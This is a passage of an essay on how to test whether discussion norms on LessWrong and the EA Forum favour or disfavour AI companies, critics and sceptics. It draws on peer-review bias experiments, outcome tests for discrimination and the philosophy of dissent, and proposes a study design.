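In *Publication Prejudices*, Mahoney (1977) tried this on 75 referees from a journal that promoted behaviourist methods, such as rewarding children for schoolwork. Other psychologists argued that such rewards reduce a child's interest in the task once the rewards stop. Mahoney invented an experiment on the question and asked the referees to review a short report of it. Every copy had the same introduction and methods. In one version, children who had won prizes for solving puzzles later showed more interest in the puzzles than children who had played with them without prizes. In another, Mahoney swapped the group labels, so the rewarded children showed less interest.

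He got 67 reviews back. On a scale from 0 to 6, the referees who saw these two versions gave the following average scores.

| | Result the referees favoured | Result they opposed |
|---|---|---|
| Relevance of the topic | 5.2 | 4.9 |
| Method | 4.2 | 2.4 |
| Presentation of data | 4.3 | 2.6 |
| Scientific contribution | 4.3 | 2.4 |
| Recommendation to publish | 3.2 | 1.8 |
| Referees who noticed an error | 25% | 71% |

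Because of a typing mistake, the report divided eight children into groups of three, which is impossible. Only 3 of the 12 referees who saw the welcome result pointed out the error, compared with 10 of the 14 who saw the unwelcome one.

These groups are small, and Mahoney recruited nobody from the opposing school, so he could not show that its members would have had the opposite bias. In an earlier experiment, Abramowitz and colleagues (1975) sent more and less liberal referees a report on the psychological well-being of student activists and other students, and swapped the two groups in one version. The referees' politics sometimes affected whether they thought the paper publishable, but had little effect on how they scored it against specific scientific criteria. This is more encouraging than Mahoney's result, in which even the score for method changed. Narrow questions may leave less room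 for bias than a very general verdict such as a karma vote.

Reviewers can also prefer one kind of result without having a theory to defend. *Positive-outcome bias in peer review* (2010), a summary from the European Association of Science Editors, describes an experiment with 210 reviewers for two orthopaedic journals. Some read a medical trial that found a difference between treatments, and others read a version that found none. The reviewers were more likely to recommend the positive version, scored its methods higher though the methods were identical, and found fewer errors in it. The size of such biases is uncertain. Discover magazine covered a later, preregistered experiment and noted that similar earlier studies had generally found larger effects.

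A referee who judges a paper differently when its result is reversed is not necessarily biased. Suppose she is 90% sure that rewards do no harm, and thinks that 80% of experiments like this one are sound. A sound experiment gives the right answer, and a faulty one gives each answer half the time. If the result matches her view, the probability that the experiment is sound rises to 88% (0.72/0.82). If it contradicts her view, the probability falls to 44% (0.08/0.18). She therefore has a good reason to put less trust in the version that contradicts her view, even though the methods are word for word the same.

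She has no such excuse for overlooking an impossible number in the version she likes. If nearly everyone in a community shares her view, errors in papers they like will survive because nobody looks for them. On LessWrong, this could protect a badly argued attack on OpenAI or a careless forecast of doom.

Many arguments about AI can't be rewritten to reach the opposite conclusion. An experimenter can easily change a report that a model failed a safety test into a report that it passed, but nobody can reverse the conclusion of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* and keep its premises. The stakes can also change with the conclusion, because a reader who thinks false reassurance does more harm than a false alarm will want more evidence that a model is safe than that it is dangerous. The experimenter should therefore ask readers how good the evidence is, rather than whether it is good enough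 to act on.

### Outcome: see what holds up later

Reversal requires specially written texts, but a researcher can also study real decisions and their outcomes. The economist Gary Becker proposed this for bank loans. If a bank sets a higher standard for one group, only exceptionally reliable members of that group will get loans, so they will repay more often than other borrowers. Similarly, if critics of AI companies need better evidence than defenders to get the same reception, criticisms that only just succeed should hold up better over time than comparable defenses.

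Card, DellaVigna and colleagues (2020), in *Are Referees and Editors in Economics Gender Neutral?*, used this idea to study submissions to four leading economics journals. Male and female referees judged women's papers the same way relative to men's, but among papers with similar evaluations, women's received about 25% more citations. If citations measure quality, referees of both sexes were holding women to a higher standard. Editors mostly followed the referees, and were 1.7 percentage points less likely to invite women to revise a paper than if they had been trying to maximise citations.

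Another possible explanation, which Card and colleagues suggested in their 2019 working paper, is that women write more of the empirical papers that attract citations. When they allowed for this in a smaller sample, the gap shrank somewhat, but the estimates were too imprecise to settle the question. Citations may also be biased. The economists they surveyed believed that women get about 6% fewer citations than men for work of the same quality. If they are right, the referees' standard for women was even higher than it appeared.

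This kind of study could detect a bias that opposing groups on a forum share. For example, critics and defenders of the AI companies might underrate sceptical posts equally. Comparing the two groups' votes would then show no difference, but sceptical posts with modest karma would turn out to be right more often than other posts with the same karma.

Card and colleagues compared papers with similar evaluations because simple averages can mislead. Suppose a forum accepts any post with at least a 60% chance of being upheld by later evidence, whatever its conclusion. It accepts 100 posts critical of AI companies and 100 friendly to them.

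| | Critical posts | Friendly posts |
|---|---|---|
| Strong posts (95% upheld) | 70 | 20 |
| Marginal posts (60% upheld) | 30 | 80 |
| Average share upheld | 84.5% | 67% |

The marginal posts hold up 60% of the time on both sides, so both sides faced the same bar. The critical posts hold up much better on average because the critics wrote more strong posts, not because they faced a higher bar.

In *The Problem of Infra-marginality in Outcome Tests for Discrimination*, Simoiu, Corbett-Davies and Goel (2016) analysed 4.5 million traffic stops in North Carolina to see whether police searched drivers of some races on weaker suspicion. They found that this trap is a practical problem, because comparing how often searches of each race succeeded sometimes gave misleading results. To avoid the trap, a researcher needs to know which decisions were close. Moderators could record this when they accept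 a first post, but the public data do not show it.

Gaebler and Goel (2024), in *A Simple, Statistically Robust Test of Discrimination*, offer a partial solution that uses acceptance rates as well as success rates. If deciders accept one group less often, and the people they accept from it succeed more often, they must have held that group to a higher standard. The main condition for their proof is that the group's share of the candidates at each quality level either keeps rising or keeps falling as quality rises.

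Suppose the critics in the example submitted 110 posts and the defenders 150, and the forum accepted 91% of the critics' posts and 67% of the defenders'. Critics would then have both the higher acceptance rate and the higher success rate, so a researcher would be right to find no evidence of a double standard.

Now suppose critics had submitted 200 posts, half of them too weak to accept. Their acceptance rate would be 50%, their accepted posts would still hold up better, and the researcher would wrongly conclude that critics had faced a higher bar. The condition fails here because critics wrote most of the best and most of the worst posts, but few of those in between. That could easily happen on LessWrong, where the companies' critics include both well-informed insiders and angry newcomers.

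The measured outcome also has to be what the deciders cared about. Canay, Mogstad and Mountjoy (2024), in *On the Use of Outcome Tests for Detecting Bias in Decision Making*, show that these tests are logically invalid under a more flexible model in which decisions depend less tightly on the outcome. A moderator who values originality as well as accuracy might accept a new argument that is more likely to be wrong than an old one they reject. If one side writes more of the new arguments, its accepted posts will be wrong more often even if the moderator isn't biased against the other side.

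Rejected work is harder to track, but it can reveal mistakes that don't show up in accepted work. Siler, Lee and Bero (2015), in *Measuring the Effectiveness of Scientific Gatekeeping*, tracked 1,008 manuscripts submitted to three leading medical journals. The journals' judgements were fairly good overall, since papers that editors rejected without review later got fewer citations than papers they sent to referees. But the journals had rejected the 14 papers that became the most cited, 12 of them without review.

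That does not show bias against any particular view, and citation counts for rejected work need careful interpretation. *The effectiveness of journals as arbiters of scientific impact* points out that authors may improve a rejected paper before publishing it elsewhere, and that a prominent journal brings its papers extra citations. Similarly, a good post that LessWrong rejects may end up on a blog with 20 readers, so its obscurity wouldn't be evidence that the moderators were right to reject it.

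For AI risk, the best outcomes to use are those of factual claims and dated forecasts, because anyone can check whether a company later confirmed an accusation or a predicted ability arrived on time. The claim that advanced AI will kill everyone can't be checked yet. Later karma is a poor substitute because the same voters might repeat their earlier bias.

### Procedure: look at how the community handles criticism

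Helen Longino, a philosopher of science, proposed norms that people can apply without first agreeing on who is right. In *The Fate of Knowledge* (2002), she argues that a community's beliefs deserve trust when the community meets four conditions.

- **Venues.** Critics have recognised public places to publish their objections.
- **Uptake.** Members respond to criticism and sometimes change their views because of it.
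- **Public standards.** Critics and defenders can appeal to shared criteria that everybody can see.
- **Tempered equality.** What people say counts because of its merits, not because of their power. Equality is "tempered" because expertise can still earn someone more of a hearing.

LessWrong does fairly well at giving critics a place to respond, because they can comment or write their own posts, and readers can read rejected submissions. Authors' power to ban their critics weakens this somewhat. The site also publishes its guidelines, although moderators sometimes act on what a comment implies without pointing to words that break a rule. Its weighted votes are harder to judge, because they could reward either good judgement or popular opinions. AI companies would do worse than the forums on most of these norms, since outsiders often cannot see the evidence behind a company's decisions.

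Longino's case for the norms is mainly philosophical, and a community could meet all four and still be wrong. More specifically, the norms could allow manufactured doubt. A tobacco company can publish studies, answer its critics in a journal and ask for a reply to each new objection. In *When is Scientific Dissent Epistemically Inappropriate?*, Miller (2021) asks who should judge whether such dissenters have really taken criticism into account, and when a community may stop answering them.

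Biddle and Leuschner (2015), in *Climate skepticism and the manufacture of doubt*, tried to identify dissent that does more harm than good to knowledge. They argue that dissent from a hypothesis is harmful if it meets all four of these conditions:

1. Wrongly rejecting the hypothesis would probably have severe consequences.
2. The dissenting research breaks established standards.
3. It avoids risks to producers at the expense of risks to the public.
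4. Those two kinds of risk fall largely on different people.

One of their examples for the second condition is bisphenol A, a chemical that resembles the hormone oestrogen. About 90% of government-funded studies of low doses linked it to harm, but none of the industry-funded studies did. Some industry researchers had used a strain of rat that is unusually insensitive to oestrogen, although toxicologists' standards call for animals that respond to the kind of substance under study.

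Biddle and Leuschner think the harm done by bad science depends partly on whether others have a reason to promote it. A poor refutation of Einstein wastes very little of physicists' time because no industry has a reason to promote it. Poor climate research can do more damage because politicians and think tanks use it to keep scientists busy answering the same objections and to make them afraid to state their conclusions firmly.

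Inmaculada de Melo-Martín and Kristen Intemann replied that these conditions miss obvious cases. By Miller's account, they pointed out that denying that HIV causes AIDS, or spreading doubts about childhood vaccines, works against the interests of drug companies, so this dissent does not favour producers. They also noted that scientists may disagree about whether someone has broken a standard, because one group sees a signal where another sees noise.

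De Melo-Martín and Intemann object more broadly to suppressing bad dissent at all. In *Who's Afraid of Dissent?* (2014), they call targeting dissent "both misguided and dangerous". In *Fighting Doubt by Promoting Warranted Trust*, they recommend concentrating on well-founded trust between scientists and the public, so that bad dissent does less damage. Nash replies in *In defense of “targeting” some dissent about science* that leaving dissent alone can also be dangerous, and that relying heavily on education has risks too. In *Is it appropriate to ‘target’ inappropriate dissent?*, Leuschner defends a mild form of targeting, revealing when somebody has manufactured the dissent, though she accepts that it is reasonable to worry about wrongly disqualifying people.

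In *Inductive risk and epistemically detrimental dissent in policy-relevant science*, Paetkau (2024) would keep Biddle and Leuschner's four conditions but treat each as a matter of degree and weigh them together. This would catch more of the obvious cases of harmful dissent, but it would be riskier on an AI forum, where members could let the severity of extinction outweigh everything else. A careful sceptic's dissent might count as harmful simply because she was wrong about something important, even if she had broken no standard. The original version would not count it as harmful as long as her work was sound.

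The original version has a different bias, because it can identify harmful dissent only when the dissent favours producers. It could identify a company's misleading study but never a critic's misleading attack on the company. Miller tries to remove this bias by asking whether a dissenting view came from a legitimate process, whether it spreads the risks of error fairly, and whether its standard of evidence could have produced an unwelcome answer. For example, an industry researcher found that nearly all the ladybirds that ate a genetically modified maize were dead after eight days, then stopped recording a second experiment after seven days and declared the maize safe.

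The question about evidence applies equally to every side in the AI disputes. A company that stops testing a model as soon as it gets a good result fails it, as does a critic who takes both good and bad behaviour as proof of hostile goals. The question about fairness is harder, because the two sides disagree about where the risks are. People who want AI development halted think the companies are risking everyone's lives, while others think a halt would deprive sick people of new medicines. Miller discusses the same problem with AIDS deniers, who believed the treatment was the danger. He would rely on whichever view is more likely to be based on knowledge, but people disagree about which view of AI risk that is.

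### Restatement: say it politely

A civility norm should stop insults without stopping ideas. You can test whether it does by removing the offending words from a post that broke the norm and checking whether any claim has disappeared. If the content survives, the norm restricted only how it was expressed, but if part of the argument can't be made politely at all, the norm is excluding that argument.

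Nobody seems to have tried this systematically on forum posts, but there are successful examples of restatement. Ryan Greenblatt's criticism of Anthropic's security policy made a serious accusation without abuse. Biddle and Leuschner did something similar with a more emotive case, in which the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, had offered scientists $10,000 for work contradicting a United Nations report on the climate. They looked for broken standards, which other people can check, instead of resting their case on the obvious accusation that the institute was trying to buy results. They avoided relying on motives partly because some climate sceptics are sincere and partly because motives are very hard to prove. They also noted that scientists who want fame or money often do good work.

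Accusations of bad faith are the hard case, because the motive can be the content. In the dispute over Anthropic's secret non-disparagement agreements, Oliver Habryka called a co-founder's statement "a straightforward lie". That accusation combines several claims:

- The co-founder said some agreements had been unclear about whether people could mention them.
- The agreements Habryka had seen explicitly forbade it.
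- The co-founder knew this.
- He meant to mislead people.

The first two claims are easy to make politely, and together they are serious, but they could still describe an honest mistake. If the last two are true and nobody may say so, readers lose important information, because a lie gives them much more reason than a mistake does to doubt the next statement.

A rule against every accusation of bad faith therefore fails the test. A rule that requires critics to give evidence for each claim, including claims about what someone knew, does much better. It lets a critic write "he signed this agreement in March, so he knew in June what it said". It still stops a critic from stating a mere suspicion as fact, although the critic could call it a suspicion.

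This test gives the wrong answer if a careless or hostile person does the restating. An opponent may turn "your leaders are endangering my children" into "some stakeholders have concerns" and then claim nothing was lost. The original author should approve the new version, and readers who have each seen only one of the versions should list the claims in it. If the lists for the two versions differ, the restatement has changed the content.

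A polite version of an argument may also reach fewer people, even if it keeps every claim, because rudeness attracts attention, as Diana Mutz found with arguments on television. Whether that is a fault depends on whether people would have paid attention to the argument or to the quarrel.

### Cost: find out who pays for compliance

A rule can be reasonable and fairly enforced but much harder for one side to follow. The last test is to measure this difference in difficulty, provide help with following the rule, and check whether the gap between the two sides narrows.

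Answering demands for information can take a scientist a lot of time and money, as it did for the climate scientist Michael Mann. In 1998 Mann and two colleagues published a graph of past temperatures shaped like a hockey stick, with a sharp rise in the twentieth century. After two critics attacked the graph, the congressman Joe Barton sent Mann a letter demanding computer code, the locations of his data, lists of his funders and a detailed account of his work for the United Nations panel on climate change. It might be fair to ask a scientist for any of these. But Barton implied a legal power he did not have, and as Biddle and Leuschner recount, Mann had to hire lawyers and put aside his teaching and research to respond.

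Suppose 50 critics and 50 defenders of AI companies each draft a post for a forum that requires sources. At first, 20 of the critics and 35 of the defenders meet the requirement. The forum then gives everyone ten hours with a research assistant who knows where companies publish their policies and court filings. Afterwards, 34 critics and 38 defenders meet it. The gap shrinks from 30 percentage points to 8, which suggests most of it came from a lack of time or skill. The remaining 8 points could reflect documents that only the companies hold, or false claims.

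A research assistant cannot find a document that a company keeps secret. If the assistant's help had made no difference, the forum would also have to try a different kind of help, such as an independent auditor with access to company records, before concluding that the critics' arguments were bad.

Other groups need different help. A sceptic might benefit most from a short guide to the existing replies to sceptical arguments, since LessWrong's moderators often reject newcomers for not knowing them. A researcher who writes poor English might need an editor, now that the site restricts AI-written text. Standards can also burden companies. Navaie treats getting organisations to adopt his code for safety research as a coordination problem, because one that accepts strict rules before its rivals do may put itself at a disadvantage.

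A rule isn't unfair just because one side finds it harder to meet. False claims should be harder to support, because good evidence for them doesn't exist. The test should therefore compare how hard it is for each side to support its true claims, as far as anyone can identify them. Even when a rule does burden one side unfairly, dropping it may be worse than paying for help to meet it, because without the rule readers would have to sort out the unsupported claims themselves.

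### A study of LessWrong and the EA Forum

Researchers could combine several of these tests in one study, using public posts and votes. Two people would independently sort posts from 2025 and 2026 that take a position on AI companies or on the risk of catastrophe. The categories would be company-friendly, company-critical, sceptical, and warning of catastrophe without discussing the companies. The researchers would publish their plan first, so that they couldn't pick the comparison with the most striking result.

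A balanced panel would then rate each post without seeing its karma or author, as in the adaptation of Mosleh's method to forums. The author's name is hidden because it can sway reviewers. In *Study: Peer Reviewers Swayed by Prestige*, Henry reports an experiment in which reviewers were more likely to recommend a paper from distinguished authors than one from anonymous authors.

The raters should answer narrow questions, for the reason that Abramowitz and colleagues' experiment suggests. Does the source support the claim? Does the author mention the strongest objection? Does the post insult anyone, or allege a motive without evidence? The answers would give each post separate scores for rigor and civility.

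Raters may disagree a lot. Mahoney's referees expected their final recommendations to have a reliability of 0.72, where 1 is perfect agreement, but the actual figure was 0.30. For their scores on method it was 0.03, or almost no agreement. Clearer questions may help. When Navaie tried out his scoring system on eight papers, agreement was 0.79 on a slightly different scale.

The researchers would next form pairs of posts with similar scores but opposite conclusions, on the same topic and from the same month, by authors with similar karma. Matching would work badly if the scores were noisy. Suppose critical posts have an average true quality of 6 out of 10 and friendly posts an average of 4, and consider a pair in which both posts scored 5. The best estimate of a post's true quality is

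*r* × (its score) + (1 − *r*) × (the average for its group),

where *r* is the reliability of the scores. If *r* is 0.5, the critical post is probably worth 5.5 and the friendly one 4.5, so they only look equal. Higher karma for the critical post would then be deserved, but it would look like bias. With *r* at 0.8, the estimates are 5.2 and 4.8, which is much closer. If single raters agreed no better than Mahoney's referees did on their recommendations, averaging nine of them would bring the reliability to about 0.79. Nine raters could be three from each camp.

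For each pair, the researchers would record which post got more karma. With no bias, each side should win about half the time. About 200 pairs would be enough to detect a 60–40 split four times out of five. If raters spent 15 minutes on each of the 400 posts, the work would take 900 hours and cost $45,000 at $50 an hour.

People vote against conclusions they think are false, so a difference in karma alone would not show that the norms caused it. The researchers could therefore count how often commenters asked for evidence or objected to the tone under each post in a pair. If commenters asked for sources twice as often under sceptical posts as under equally well-sourced warnings of catastrophe, that would be good evidence of an isolated demand for rigor.

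In a separate reversal experiment, forum members would agree to review a short invented post about a fictional company's safety test, which the model either passed or failed. Both versions would contain the same planted mistake. About 60 readers per version would usually be enough to detect a difference as large as 25% versus 50% in the share who noticed the mistake. Telling members in advance that the posts might be invented would make them a little more suspicious but avoid most of the deception. Of the 57 referees who answered Mahoney's follow-up questionnaire, 13 had reacted badly, mainly because he had deceived them.

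Rejections would be the weakest part, because only LessWrong publishes them and there may be too few from each side. The researchers should analyse the software's rejections separately from the moderators' decisions.

| View | Results that would support it |
|---|---|
| The norms shield AI companies | Critical posts lose most pairs against friendly posts and draw more demands for evidence. Readers notice the planted mistake more often when the model fails its test. |
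| The forums are biased against AI companies | Friendly posts lose most pairs and draw more demands for evidence. Readers notice the mistake more often when the model passes. |
| The norms exclude sceptics | Sceptical posts lose most pairs against warnings of catastrophe and draw more demands for evidence or complaints about tone. |
| The norms mostly reward good arguments | Posts with higher scores get more karma, whatever their conclusion. Each side wins about half the pairs, and reversal makes little difference. |
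| The norms are fair in application but unequal in effect | Each side wins about half the pairs, but one side's posts score lower for rigor until their authors get help with evidence. |

Several of these could be true at once. LessWrong's voters might be biased against both Anthropic and sceptics, while the EA Forum's might be biased against neither. Readers could also apply one norm evenly and the other unevenly, for example by forgiving rudeness equally on all sides but asking only some authors for sources.

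The study would still miss people who never posted. It would be more convincing if people who disagree about the forums helped design it. Before anyone sees the scores, Alfour, Habryka and a prominent sceptic could agree on the questions for the raters, and each could write down which results would change their mind.
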